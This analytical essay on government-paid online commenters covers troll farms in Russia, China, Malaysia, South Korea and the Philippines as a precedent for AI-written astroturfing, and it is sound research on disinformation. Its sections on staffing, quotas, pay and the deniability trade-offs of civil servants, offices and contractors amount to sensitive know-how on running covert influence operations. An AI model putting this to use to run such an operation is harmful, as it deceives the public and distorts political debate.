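# Government-Paid Online Commenters as a Precedent for AI-Written Astroturfing

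## What government-paid commenting is and which cases are documented

Government-paid commenters post online on a government's behalf while posing as ordinary citizens. They have worked on social media, news sites and local discussion boards, where they praise the authorities, attack critics or change the subject. A discussion on the city forum of Astrakhan, in southern Russia, gives an idea of what a reader sees. It began with a post alleging that foreign mercenaries were fighting for Ukraine and linking to a video of two supposed American soldiers in Mariupol. A user named Yana24 objected that the footage proved nothing and that Russia was blaming Ukraine for its own conduct. Another user told Yana24 to read the text properly and linked to a further report. Then someone accused the West of double standards and added a satirical picture.

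Paid commenters at the "troll factory" in St Petersburg staged arguments online, according to Marat Burkhard, a blogger who worked there for two months. He told RFE/RL, a broadcaster long funded by the United States government, that a colleague in another department wrote the opening post and a team of three replied. One played the "villain" and criticised the authorities so that the exchange would feel authentic, the second answered with a link, and the third answered with an image. They had to include keywords for search engines and work through 35 municipal forums, including those for Astrakhan, Biysk and Bryansk. Burkhard doubted that real people read the comments.

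Anyone judging that thread by opinion alone would have taken Yana24 for the one genuine citizen in it.

### The terms

A government-paid commenter is someone whom a government or its contractor pays or orders to post while posing as an ordinary citizen. The definition includes orders mainly because of China, where government commenters may not be paid extra for posting. They are popularly called the 50c party, after a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) per comment. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) examined leaked emails from one district and found no sign of payment per comment or any other extra pay. Nearly all the commenters already had government jobs. King, Pan and Roberts guess that commenting was part of the job, or at least helped in performance reviews.

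In Malaysia, the term "cybertroopers" covers more than government-paid commenters. Mustaffa (2024), in *When Opposition is Extremism*, applies it to coordinated groups who push political messages online, "either paid or voluntary". Some of these groups have a state background. Sunway University's *Digital Media and Disinformation in Malaysia* traces the teams to bloggers whom the state won over after its losses in the 2008 general election. Because the term also includes volunteers, calling someone a cybertrooper doesn't show that they were paid.

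Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, is organised activity made to look like spontaneous public opinion. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) defines political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. An influence operation is any coordinated effort to shape public debate for a political end, and it is covert when the sponsor stays hidden.

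Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB), meaning organised attempts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, mainly through fake accounts. When Meta finds a case, it removes the whole network at once (a "takedown") and often publishes a report. The report may include an attribution, a finding that a named person or body is behind the network.

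CIB and paid commenting overlap only partly. Plenty of CIB has no government behind it, and a rule about fake accounts would miss some of the Chinese accounts that King and colleagues examined. Those accounts were registered to real people, usually government employees, who posted about their children, sports teams and pop stars and mixed in the posts their office had asked for.

### Who counts as a paid commenter

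People who complain about government trolls often conflate groups that differ in who pays them and what they hide. A ministry that posts under its own name may be spreading propaganda, but readers know its source. Volunteers argue the government's case because they believe it. Chinese internet users call them "bring your own grainers" to distinguish them from the 50c party. In Malaysia, according to Mustaffa, paid cybertroopers typically work under a central command, while volunteers are likely to be scattered.

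Party workers are harder to classify. They may be paid and may hide it, but the money comes from a campaign, not the state. Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021), in *Industrialized Disinformation*, give the example of Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the US Democratic presidential nomination, which hired hundreds of operators to amplify support on Twitter. This was campaign activity, since no public body was the client. The distinction is less clear where one party has held power for a long time, and Mustaffa warns that the line between government and party interests can disappear.

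Some operations deliberately mix paid commenters with volunteers. In 2022 a Russian outfit called Cyber Front Z used an open channel on the messaging service Telegram to urge its more than 100,000 followers to flood the posts of Ukraine's supporters with pro-Russian comments. It also paid staff to post such comments from fake accounts, and a celebrity reading the replies could not have told the paid comments from the volunteers'. The Meta investigators who removed the network think the staff were probably there to make the appeal to volunteers look successful (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022, *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*).

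Someone is a paid commenter if a public body paid for or ordered their comment and they hid this. Neither fact is usually visible in the comment.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Criminal convictions are the best evidence available, because a court examines who gave the order and the accused can respond. South Korea has several such convictions. *Supreme Court upholds conviction of Blue House staff* (Lee, 2026) reports the final ruling against two former presidential secretaries. They were charged with conspiring with the head of the Defense Security Command, a military body, to have its personnel pose as ordinary citizens and post in support of the president between July 2011 and February 2013. The Supreme Court had earlier upheld a four-year sentence for Won Sei-hoon, the former head of the National Intelligence Service. Eleven of the 13 justices accepted that Won broke the law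 by instructing agents to post in favour of the ruling party's presidential candidate, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lesson from the ruling*. The Asia Business Daily reported that a two-year sentence for a former head of the military's Cyber Command was also upheld.

Courts are slow, though, and rule only on the charges before them. The secretaries' case ended almost thirteen years after the last of the conduct at issue, and the trial court found only part of the charges proven. A conviction therefore establishes that an operation existed and who directed it, but may leave its full size unknown. An indictment is weaker evidence because it sets out only what prosecutors allege. This applies to the US charges against 13 Russians over operations aimed at the United States, although GIJN's *How They Did It* notes that they contain a wealth of detail.

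Leaked records are almost as strong as court judgments as evidence, and they can be better at showing how an operation works from day to day. The Chinese emails came from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of some 468,000 people in Jiangxi province, and an anonymous blogger published them in December 2014. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from them and traced 99.3 per cent to more than 200 government agencies. The emails do not show whether the directions originated in Zhanggong or higher up, and any statement about the rest of China is an extrapolation from one district. A leak may also be forged or selective, but in this case a state-owned newspaper responded to an early version of the study with an editorial that, in the researchers' reading, appeared to admit that the 50c party exists.

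Platform attributions are far more common and far harder to check. In August 2022, for example, Nimmo and colleagues announced the removal of 596 Facebook accounts, 180 Pages, 11 Groups and 72 Instagram accounts that had praised Malaysia's governing coalition and promoted the police. They wrote that their investigation "found links to the Royal Malaysia Police", but they did not publish those links. They did report that posting picked up on weekdays and paused for lunch, and that about $6,000 of advertising was paid for mostly in ringgit. This evidence fits an office somewhere in Malaysia, but it fits a party office or a marketing firm as well as it fits the police.

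The police denied it in a statement within days (The Malaysian Insight, *Police deny link to troll farm after Meta exposé*, 2022). A month later the national police chief denied it again and told reporters that the force's own commercial crime department was investigating (The Vibes, 2022). Outsiders have little evidence to judge who is right, because Meta can see account data that nobody else can, and the police had an obvious interest in denial and were investigating themselves.

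There are still reasons to give such attributions weight. Meta's *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked a network of 39 Facebook accounts, 16 Pages, two Groups and 26 Instagram accounts to "individuals associated with the US military". Meta also shared those findings with independent researchers, who published a report on the network. Because Meta is a US company, simple national bias is a less likely explanation for the Malaysian finding. But "links to" and "associated with" do not show that a police force or an army ordered the work, or that anyone was paid.

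Interviews with former workers provide details that platforms cannot see, such as wages, instructions and the mood in the office. Burkhard's account is detailed and was not the only one, since the RFE/RL interviewer mentioned that three people had given the broadcaster interviews the week before. However, Burkhard openly loathed the workplace, and someone posting on the forum floor would not be well placed to know who funded it. The interview is good evidence that a company paid people to pose as citizens, but we can only infer from it that the Russian state backed the company.

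The weakest evidence is inference from behaviour, where an outside observer judges that certain accounts look organised. The observer may rely on coordination signals, which are traces shared by accounts, such as timing or matching text, that suggest a single operator. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker*, a guide to spotting Russian trolls, says that one can seldom be certain whether an account belongs to a troll operation or to someone who merely agrees with it, and advises combining many indicators over a long period. Inference can also point to the wrong country. Researchers at Clemson University, who first noticed a small part of the Malaysian network, initially suspected that it came from China.

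Ordinary users are worse than researchers at identifying paid commenters. King and colleagues found that 65 per cent of posts by people accused of belonging to the 50c party taunted foreign countries or argued over politics. None of the 200 posts they sampled at random from the leaked archive did either. Users suspected quarrelsome people, but the real paid commenters mostly posted cheerleading. Those accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank.

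This ranking applies to evidence of who was behind an operation, but a former employee's account can easily be more useful than a platform's report for learning how the work was done.

### Eight cases

| Country | Who paid or gave the orders | Period | Audience | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Royal Malaysia Police, according to Meta; the police deny it | Takedown in 2022 | Domestic | Platform attribution by Nimmo and colleagues |
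| China | Zhanggong district authorities | 2013–14 | Domestic | Leaked emails, analysed by King and colleagues |
| Russia | Internet Research Agency, St Petersburg; state backing inferred | From 2013 | Domestic, later also foreign | Former employees' accounts to RFE/RL |
| South Korea | Intelligence service, presidential staff and military commands | About 2011–13 | Domestic | Convictions, reported by Lee and Korea JoongAng Daily |
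| Philippines | Police | 2019–20 | Domestic | Platform attribution, cited by Bradshaw and colleagues |
| Honduras | Public institutions, including the national television station | Reported in 2020 | Domestic | Shared internet addresses and platform attribution, cited by Bradshaw and colleagues |
| Azerbaijan | An unnamed state actor | Takedown in 2019–20 | Domestic | Platform attribution, cited by Bradshaw and colleagues |
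| United States | Individuals associated with the military | Takedown in 2022 | Foreign | Platform attribution by Meta |

Only the Chinese and South Korean cases are supported by documents or judgments that show officials directing the work. The evidence for five of the eight cases comes largely from a platform's own statements. Honduras also fits poorly because the accounts there were automated, so the institutions may have needed hardly any human commenters.

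### Counting countries

The Oxford Internet Institute's series of inventories is the widest survey of the subject. *The Global Disinformation Order* (2019), in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reproduces its counts of 28 countries in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019. Bradshaw and colleagues counted 81 for 2020.

The researchers counted "cyber troops", which they define as government or political party actors tasked with manipulating public opinion online. They searched news articles for terms such as "bot", "troll" and "sock puppet", scored each outlet for credibility and discarded the least reliable. Research assistants then read the wider literature and drafted a case study for each country, and outside experts checked the drafts. This is a sensible way to find reported cases, but its results depend on what the press covers. For more than thirty countries, among them China, Malaysia, the Philippines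 and South Korea, the team relied on English-language reporting, and the researchers expect that some activity has never become public.

Bradshaw and colleagues' definition covers more than paid commenting. They found government agencies involved in 62 countries and parties or politicians in 61, with much overlap. In 2020 they began counting state-funded media as government agencies, so some of the 62 may be included only because of broadcasters widely known to belong to the state. The figures for account types are more useful here, with 79 of the 81 countries having accounts run by people and 57 having automated ones.

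Country counts don't measure the volume of comments. China, where the team found a large permanent apparatus, and Germany, which it placed among countries with small and temporary teams, each add one to the total. The rise from 70 to 81 countries could reflect more manipulation, more journalists looking for it, or both. The University of Oxford's *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* (2021) presented the rise as growth of 15 per cent in a year, which is correct for the number of countries but doesn't measure the number of comments. Takedown totals are a slightly better guide to volume. By the inventory's count, Twitter removed 294,096 accounts and Facebook 10,893 between January 2019 and November 2020. These figures depend on what each company caught and chose to announce, and one account may post once or ten thousand times.

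### People and governments

In most of these cases, people wrote comments for a government. Shifts, lunch breaks and disgruntled employees who talk to broadcasters presumably come from using people. The power to make civil servants post, or to have the police investigate an allegation against the police, comes from having a government as the client. A language model can replace the writers while the government remains the client. How far the older cases can serve as a precedent for AI-written astroturfing therefore depends on which of their features came from the people and which from the government.

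State backing and hired commenters don't always occur together. China has a commercial "Internet water army" of hired commenters who post for any company willing to pay, without state backing. The Honduran operation was state-backed but needed few people to type posts, and its accounts all traced back to a single range of internet addresses.

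## How governments organised and paid commenters

Paid commenting is mostly office work. A client who wants something defended finds a budget, and a manager chooses the day's theme and writes instructions. A worker then logs in as somebody else, posts a comment, and sends a supervisor proof of it. The supervisor reports the total to a superior, and somebody pays at the end of the month. We don't have evidence of all these steps from any single case. Russia comes closest, because US prosecutors described how the St Petersburg troll factory was managed and former employees described the daily work.

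### The Internet Research Agency, step by step

The factory belonged to a company called the Internet Research Agency (IRA). According to Nimmo and colleagues, in 2013 it had an office in the suburb of Olgino, where teams posted pro-government comments on forums and the blogging site LiveJournal, and its main target was the Russian opposition. It began targeting Americans only later.

The hardest thing to document is who commissioned the work. In a February 2018 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that the Internet Research Agency (IRA) was funded by Concord, a group of companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government contracts. They did not allege that a ministry gave the orders. In 2019, the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the IRA had acted at the Kremlin's direction in the 2016 election, though it blacked out many passages of its published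 report. Prigozhin denied any connection for years, then said in February 2023 that he had founded and run the agency. His admission settles whose company it was, but the state's role as client remains a finding by US officials, which Russia denies.

According to the indictment, by September 2016 the Internet Research Agency (IRA) was submitting monthly budgets to Concord of more than 73 million roubles (over $1.25 million), including about a million roubles for bonuses. Concord allegedly recorded the payments as software support and spread them over about fourteen bank accounts. The budget covered work aimed at Russians as well as foreigners, so the American operation accounted for only part of it.

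Russia's Internet Research Agency also paid many people who didn't write comments. US prosecutors said it had hundreds of employees, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, computer systems and finance. By July 2016, more than 80 people worked on the team targeting Americans.

The best source on the daily themes and written instructions is a former employee, Lyudmila Savchuk, an activist who took a job at the IRA in early 2015. She described the routine to Adrian Chen for *The Agency* (2015), a New York Times Magazine article. Staff received a stream of "technical tasks", which set out point by point what to argue about the latest news. Outsiders normally see such instructions only after a leak. Cyber Front Z, a 2022 group that Nimmo and colleagues linked to people from the old IRA, is a partial exception, because it posted target lists for volunteers on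 Telegram several times a day. One list in May 2022 contained the accounts of Finland's prime minister, the message to send her and an English sentence to paste.

Some commenters wrote under invented personas. Savchuk helped to write the blog of a fictional fortune-teller who gave advice on relationships and weight loss and occasionally commented on geopolitics. According to the indictment, the American team worked day and night shifts to match US time zones and had lists of US holidays so that its characters would celebrate on the right days. Cyber Front Z put far less effort into its personas. Its workers received logins for bare accounts, some apparently bought from account farms, and used them on their own devices. Nimmo and colleagues describe the staff as little more than a typing pool.

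Savchuk worked two twelve-hour days and then had two days off. Over each pair of shifts she had to produce five political posts, ten non-political ones and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts, or one item every seven to nine minutes if she took no breaks. The Russian news outlet Fontanka, whose reporting Nimmo and colleagues draw on, put the target at Cyber Front Z at 200 posts a day. An eight-hour day would leave less than two and a half minutes for each.

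Savchuk's managers tracked page views, post counts and blog rankings, and team leaders handed out bonuses and fines. The American team's managers kept reports on audience size, likes and reposts, and reviewed content. In September 2016 a reviewer criticised whoever ran "Secured Borders", a fake American anti-immigration group on Facebook, for publishing too few posts against Hillary Clinton. The leaked Zhanggong archive is the clearest record of workers reporting to an office and the office reporting to its superiors. Some state-linked operators have since used language models to do this reporting.

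Savchuk earned 41,000 roubles a month, then about $777. Seven years later, Cyber Front Z was offering 45,000 roubles, then about $440. If its workers all met their target and worked 15 to 22 days a month, each comment cost about 10 to 15 US cents in wages. According to legend, the 50c party's commenters were paid eight US cents a comment.

According to the Senate committee, IRA staff produced over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, compared with nearly 3,400 advertisements. Advertising was a small part of the work, although it was the easiest part for outsiders to trace.

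### How Malaysia's cybertroopers began

Organised commenting in Malaysia started within a political party, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), which led every government from independence until 2018. By 2004 UMNO had a "new media unit" of cybertroopers, according to Khoo (2016). The unit kept up with its opponents in that year's election but then fell behind. In 2008 the governing coalition, Barisan Nasional, lost its two-thirds majority in parliament and control of several states. Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, prime minister at the time, admitted that the leadership had thought newspapers and television mattered while young people were looking at text messages and blogs.

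Leong and Loh report in *State-sponsored disinformation through digital media in Malaysia* that the state won over bloggers after that defeat and recruited them to a government new media unit. The bloggers later moved to social media and popular forums, where they posted under false identities. Some of their work was attack and rebuttal, and some was meant to give an impression of public support for the government.

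UMNO put its online activists under its information technology bureau, and ten conventions in 2012 aimed to recruit 10,000 cybertroopers, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Now Ahmad plots a new army of cyber troopers* (2016). Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) noted a "palpable increase" in online commentators paid by the government and political parties.

Even the people involved are unsure how many commenters were paid. Ibrahim (2017), in *Up close and personal with Umno cyber troopers*, interviewed a veteran blogger known as Budak Sri Kinta, who had started as a volunteer after the 2008 defeat. He said that thousands of people did this work, most of them volunteers, with some full-timers from the IT bureau. Party leaders gave him allowances for his telephone and internet bills. When Ibrahim asked him about a claim that some cybertroopers received RM500 to RM3,000 a month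 through the Prime Minister's Office, he did not deny it. Another blogger, Faisal Rohban, said he had never been paid and mentioned gifts such as power banks. He also said his colleagues were increasingly writing under their own names. The attendance of 3,500 at an UMNO convention in November 2017 is therefore poor evidence of how many commenters were paid.

### Who paid in Malaysia

The most detailed account of the payments comes from the corruption trial of Rosmah Mansor, the wife of Najib Razak, Malaysia's prime minister from 2009 to 2018. The trial concerned solar power for rural schools in Sarawak. In September 2020 her former aide Rizal Mansor testified that in 2012, on her instruction, he had set up a team of cybertroopers to monitor social media and answer accusations against her. He said she gave him RM100,000 in cash every month, worth about $32,000 when the team began. Over nearly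 six years that comes to about RM7 million.

Rizal described a small firm with three pay grades. According to Bernama's *‘Papagomo’, ‘Parpukari’ among cybertroopers paid to back-up Rosmah* (2020), three or four team leaders, some of them well-known bloggers, got RM5,000 a month, another 12 to 15 bloggers got around RM3,000, and about 30 "Facebookers" got around RM2,000.

These figures don't match the budget. They total between RM111,000 and RM125,000 a month for at least 45 people, although Rizal had put the team at about 40. The defence calculated that the payments fell short of RM100,000, and Rosmah's lawyer, Jagjit Singh, accused Rizal of keeping much of the money. Rizal denied this but conceded that he had issued no receipts and that some cybertroopers had not received their pay. He explained that he sometimes gave the money to one person to distribute, The Edge Malaysia reported.

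Jagjit, for the defence, argued that the RM100,000 came from the Prime Minister's Office and not from Rosmah. Rizal said that he collected it from her and did not know its source. Both men had reasons to slant what they said, since Rosmah was on trial for bribery and prosecutors had originally charged Rizal too. But Malay Mail (2020) reported that Rizal held a post in the "First Lady of Malaysia" office, a special department under the Prime Minister's Department. If his account of the team is true, someone on the public payroll was running it, regardless of who supplied the money.

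The other possible source of payments was the Special Affairs Department, known as Jasa, which also came under the prime minister. In June 2018, a month after Barisan Nasional lost power, the reporter Radzi Razak wrote in *As funding dries up, Umno cybertroopers fade away or switch sides* that Jasa had paid a number of UMNO's online activists and that businessmen close to Najib or other party leaders had paid others. Razak named no source for the claim about Jasa, and UMNO has never acknowledged paying anyone. One activist told him that the pay scale came from the party's IT bureau. A party office may therefore have set the rates while a government department paid the activists, which would make it hard for an outsider to tell which of them was the client.

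Syarul Ema Rena Abu Samah, a former UMNO blogger who changed sides in 2014, said that one person had received RM3 million for an election project, far more than a monthly wage. Her account is the only source given for the figure, and she was by then working against her former employers.

Razak's sources also said that senior leaders chose the issues and coordinators passed them on to informal teams. Sometimes the leaders gave the briefing in person. Santos (2017) reports in *Zahid tells Umno cybertroopers to woo young adults on social media* that in December 2017 the deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, told some 1,300 supporters and cybertroopers to be ready to answer opposition propaganda and to win over voters aged 18 to 29.

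Tweets from 28 April 2012, the day of a large rally for Bersih, a movement for clean elections, show what a written script can look like once it reaches the public. In *Feeling the chill*, Johns and Cheong searched 54,790 tweets carrying the movement's hashtag for identical texts from different accounts. They found 1,117 such messages, posted by 36 accounts. At least 175 followed one template, which opened with "joining #bersih means", gave a reason such as sin or law-breaking, and closed by telling the reader not to join. Many of the others, read on their own, could pass for a taxi driver's complaint about lost earnings. The repetition suggests a shared script, but it doesn't show who wrote it or whether anyone was paid to post it. The 1,117 messages made up only about two per cent of the sample.

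After Barisan Nasional lost the May 2018 election, the new government disbanded Jasa and coordinators disappeared. One activist told Razak that there had been no word from headquarters since the election. Some cybertroopers offered to work for the winners.

Paid commenting continued in Malaysia. *Malaysia’s social media manipulation featured in University of Oxford survey* (Idris, 2021) reported that the Oxford inventory for 2020 placed the country in the medium-capacity group, whose teams employ full-time staff all year round. In May 2026 a man identified as Nazri told the newspaper Kosmo! Ahad about central coordinators, state-level chiefs and ordinary operators on about RM2,000 a month, according to Batam News Asia's *Paid To Provoke* (2026). Rizal said his Facebookers earned the same amount in 2012. If both men are right, the basic wage hasn't risen in fourteen years, which suggests that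 there has never been a shortage of people willing to do the job.

### The 2022 takedown

In August 2022 Meta removed the network it linked to the Royal Malaysia Police. This is the only one of these Malaysian cases in which a platform, with access to the accounts, named a state body.

Nimmo and colleagues called the network a troll farm, meaning that its operators worked in the same place. The operators' personas were thin and sometimes used stolen profile pictures, and Meta's automated systems had already caught some of them. But some of the network's Pages posed as independent news outlets, and together the Pages had about 427,000 followers. They carried memes in Malay that accused the governing coalition's critics of corruption. The network was also active on TikTok and Twitter, so Meta's figures cover only part of it.

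Meta's published evidence covers the network's personas, posts and working patterns, but not who asked for the work, what the instructions said or who drew a salary. The only spending Meta disclosed was about $6,000 on advertisements, worth some RM27,000 at the time. By Rizal's account, Rosmah's team spent nearly four times as much in a month, nearly all of it on people. If the 2022 network had a payroll, it was probably a larger expense than the advertisements, but a platform can't see what a network pays in wages.

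The police issued a two-paragraph denial and said they were gathering more information, according to SoyaCincau's *PDRM denies Meta's accusation* (2022). Syahredzan Johan of the Democratic Action Party, then in opposition, said that if Meta was right, the case showed how the government had been funding trolls with public money (Malay Mail, 2022). He offered no evidence about funding beyond Meta's report.

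*Police still investigating Meta's report on pro-govt troll farm, says IGP* (The Vibes, 2022) quotes the police chief as promising that investigators would respond if there was any development, but the police don't appear to have published a result since. This is a little surprising, because the November 2022 election brought Syahredzan's party into government and gave former targets of the network some reason to want an answer. Investigators may have found nothing, or the government may be reluctant to embarrass its own police.

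The same questions came up again in September 2026, after the AI company Anthropic exposed an influence operation in Malaysia. The politician Azalina Othman Said called for a fair investigation. Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026) noted that it was still unclear who was behind the operation, who financed it and whose interests it served.

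### Strategists, influencers and fake accounts in the Philippines

In the Philippines, clients bought the same work from the advertising industry. For *Architects of Networked Disinformation* (2018), the media scholars Jonathan Corpus Ong and Jason Cabañes interviewed 20 people who did this work for a living and observed some of the fake accounts they ran.

They found advertising and public relations executives at the top, working for political clients as well as ordinary brands. The executives designed a political campaign much as they would one for a soft drink, with a core message and a plan for spreading it. Below them were anonymous influencers, who ran popular accounts devoted to jokes, pop culture or inspirational quotations and turned the message into posts their followers would share. The lowest-paid workers used fake accounts in community groups to like, share and comment on the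 influencers' posts until they looked popular. Some of these workers were recent graduates or freelancers, and others were junior staff in politicians' offices whose duties had come to include running fake accounts.

People at each level knew only what they needed to know. An operator might receive the text of a comment without meeting the strategist who had planned the campaign. Few of those interviewed thought of themselves as trolls. They pointed to someone else who did worse things, or said that this was a side job and that people higher up were really responsible. Many didn't much like the politicians they promoted.

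Ong and Cabañes's interviewees served politicians of various parties, so some may have been campaign workers rather than government-paid commenters. A politician's aide on a public salary who runs fake accounts on the boss's orders is much closer to the definition. The study is better evidence of how contractors divide the work than of how much of it the Philippine state paid for. It also relies on what interviewees were willing to tell two academics about discreditable work, though they had little to gain by making themselves look worse.

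### Civil servants, offices and contractors

These cases come down to three ways of getting the work done.

| Arrangement | Main cases | Cost | Control | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | Zhanggong; South Korea's intelligence service | Little or no extra pay, but hours lost to other duties | Strong, through orders and appraisals | Weak, because the orders sit in government files |
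| Dedicated office | Internet Research Agency; Cyber Front Z | Wages, rent, managers and equipment | Strong, through shifts, fines and reviews | Fair if a private owner stands in between, until an employee talks |
| Contractors | Philippine strategists; bloggers on retainer in Malaysia | Fees that can end with the campaign | Loose, because the client sees what the contractor chooses to report | Strong, with several people between client and comment |

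Using civil servants as commenters seems cheap, because a district that already employs hundreds of people can add commenting to their duties without creating a budget line. Staff who depend on the state for promotion are also unlikely to refuse. But because the whole operation is run inside government, a single leaked mailbox or a determined prosecutor can connect a comment to an official.

An office costs more but can produce comments on demand, seven days a week if necessary. It also has to recruit strangers. The early Internet Research Agency (IRA) advertised widely for writers and hired several journalists by mistake. Cyber Front Z made the same mistake in 2022, and the news site Fontanka published a story about it only ten days after the job advertisements appeared.

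Governments can hire contractors to distance themselves from paid commenting. Mustaffa argues that the value of Malaysia's cybertroopers lies in plausible deniability, and there are many possible go-betweens in Malaysia. Oxford researchers found government agencies, politicians, private contractors, civil society groups and influencers all using manipulated accounts, according to Sinar Daily's *Uphill battle for media outlets to regain trust*. Using go-betweens makes a government's role harder to prove, but it also weakens the commenters' loyalty. Within weeks of the 2018 election, Malaysian cybertroopers who had worked for the money were looking for a new patron.

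Real operations mix the three arrangements. According to Rizal, Rosmah's team had a public employee at the top, bloggers on retainer in the middle and subcontracted Facebook users at the bottom.

### Why the work produced quotas and paperwork

In all three arrangements, managers count posts because it is hard to tell whether a comment changed a reader's mind. They can't even credit a comment written under a false name to its author unless the author reports it.

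Each kind of employer counts posts for a different reason. In a bureaucracy, an office uses the count to show the office above it that the work was done. Troll farm managers need to check on paid workers who may dislike the job and do as little as they can. Some workers may even undermine it. Nimmo and colleagues found Cyber Front Z workers slipping pro-Ukrainian comments in among the paid ones, possibly to sabotage the operation. Contractors need figures to justify their fees, and those figures are easy to inflate. Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm, ran fake organisations aimed at Angola, Nigeria and Gaza until Meta removed them in 2022. It appears to have bought likes partly to convince its backers that the campaigns were working.

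Rizal's team paid in cash without receipts. This left little for an investigator to seize, but it also meant Rizal couldn't prove in court that he had paid his cybertroopers. A sponsor who wants to know where the money went has to create records, which can later expose the sponsor.

Workers whose bonuses and fines depend on how much they post have good reason to write whatever is quickest. Savchuk could fill most of her quota by commenting on colleagues' posts, whether or not any outsider read them. At Cyber Front Z, posting started slowly each morning and surged towards the end of the day, as it had at troll farms in Albania and Nicaragua, possibly because people were rushing to meet their targets. Careless work also counted towards the target. The organisers once sent their followers to berate Liz Truss, then Britain's foreign secretary, on a fan page that had about 30 followers and had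 been dormant since 2018. Under a post by Finland's defence minister, just over 20 of the 255 commenting accounts belonged to Cyber Front Z, while almost 200 came from Ukraine.

Quotas do not always produce rubbish. Most of Cyber Front Z's comments were unique and many responded to the post above them, which is one reason Meta treated the network as an influence operation rather than spam. The IRA's American team tracked audiences and engagement as well as output, so its writers had some incentive to be interesting.

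Sometimes the whole purpose is to post a large volume of comments. Johns interviewed young Malaysian Chinese, many of them students, between 2016 and 2018. Johns and Cheong report that one remembered getting "a load of spam commenting" after retweeting something, and two others said they kept their political talk offline because it was safer. The interviewees also feared prosecution under Malaysia's sedition and communications laws, so the cybertroopers were only part of the reason for their caution. But the cybertroopers didn't need to persuade these students of anything, only to make open discussion unpleasant, and a quota of 200 comments a day is well suited to that.

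## How many comments were posted

A quota of 200 comments a day is only a target, and outsiders can rarely check how much a government's commenters posted. The best measurement comes from China, where King and colleagues counted the posts in leaked emails from the Zhanggong district propaganda office and used that count to estimate 448 million posts a year nationwide. The district count is reliable, but the national estimate depends on a chain of assumptions, and one step in the arithmetic is inconsistent.

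### What the emails contained

The archive has 2,341 emails from between 11 February 2013 and 28 November 2014. In most of them, workers sent the propaganda office copies of their posts to claim credit for an assignment. The office then reported to higher offices. The posts arrived as screenshots, spreadsheets, slides and plain text, often many to an email. Journalists had picked out a few examples, but King and colleagues were the first to process the archive systematically. Using hand coding and automated text extraction, they found 43,757 posts in 1,208 of the emails.

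The propaganda office made 9,159 of these posts, about a fifth of the total. The district's commerce bureau made 2,343 and the township of Shuixi 1,672, and others came from the sports bureau, the tax bureau and the district court. King and colleagues also looked for signs of automated posting and concluded that a person had written each post.

About 30 per cent of the posts had no record of where they appeared. Of the rest, 53 per cent were comments on government websites and 47 per cent were on commercial sites, mainly Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter.

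Nobody knows how the leak happened. King and colleagues checked many of the names, phone numbers, accounts and posts in the emails against outside sources, and all of them matched.

### From one district to 448 million posts

The estimate uses one year of posts and scales them up in stages.

| Stage | Calculation | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the emails, 11 February 2013 to 10 February 2014 | Direct count | 30,215 | Workers reported their posts accurately |
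| All posts in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 | The emails reveal the same share of posts as of accounts |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 × 0.62) | 0.531 | 62 per cent of residents are online, the national urban rate |
| Posts in Jiangxi province | 0.531 × (0.62 × 22.1 million + 0.275 × 23.1 million) | 10.65 million | The whole province posts at Zhanggong's rate |
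| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million | 0.7255 | Jiangxi has 14.68 million internet users |
| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million | 448.0 million | The whole country posts at Jiangxi's rate |

In the second stage, King and colleagues tried to account for commenters who don't appear in the emails. They looked for "exclusive accounts", pseudonymous Weibo accounts that did almost nothing except post for the government. To qualify, an account had to have commented on or forwarded a post by the Zhanggong government's own Weibo account and have ten followers or fewer. They found 1,031 such accounts, of which only 202 appeared in the emails. They reasoned that if the emails show about a fifth of the accounts, they probably show about a fifth of the posts too.

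The estimate depends heavily on exclusive Weibo accounts, which made only 689 of the 43,757 known posts (1.57 per cent). Without the stage that extrapolates from these accounts, the same method would give about 88 million posts a year for China.

The inconsistency is in the number of internet users in Jiangxi. The fourth stage implies 20.05 million, but the fifth divides by 14.68 million. Using either number in both stages leaves the rate at 0.531 posts per user and gives a national total of about 328 million.

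A range of 328 million to 448 million represents King and colleagues' inputs better than a single figure, but the published 448 million is still defensible. The 20.05 million comes from national rates of internet use, and if those rates are too high for Jiangxi, they are probably too high for Zhanggong too. Cutting the number of users in Zhanggong by the same proportion brings the total back to 448 million, though King and colleagues don't make this argument.

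They also estimate that 52.7 per cent of the 448 million posts went to government sites, which leaves 212 million among roughly 80 billion posts a year on commercial sites. The article gives the ratio on commercial sites as 1 in 178, but that counts all 448 million posts. Counting only the 212 million gives a ratio of about 1 in 377.

### If Zhanggong was not typical

Any error in the district's posting rate carries straight through to the national total.

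| Zhanggong's posting rate | Total by the published method | Total with one figure for Jiangxi's internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the national rate | 224 million | 164 million |
| Equal to the national rate | 448 million | 328 million |
| Half the national rate | 896 million | 656 million |

If the estimate of 448 million posts is off by a factor of two in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from 224 million to 896 million. King and colleagues gave no margin of error because they had no formal way to calculate one, but they set out their assumptions so that others could change them.

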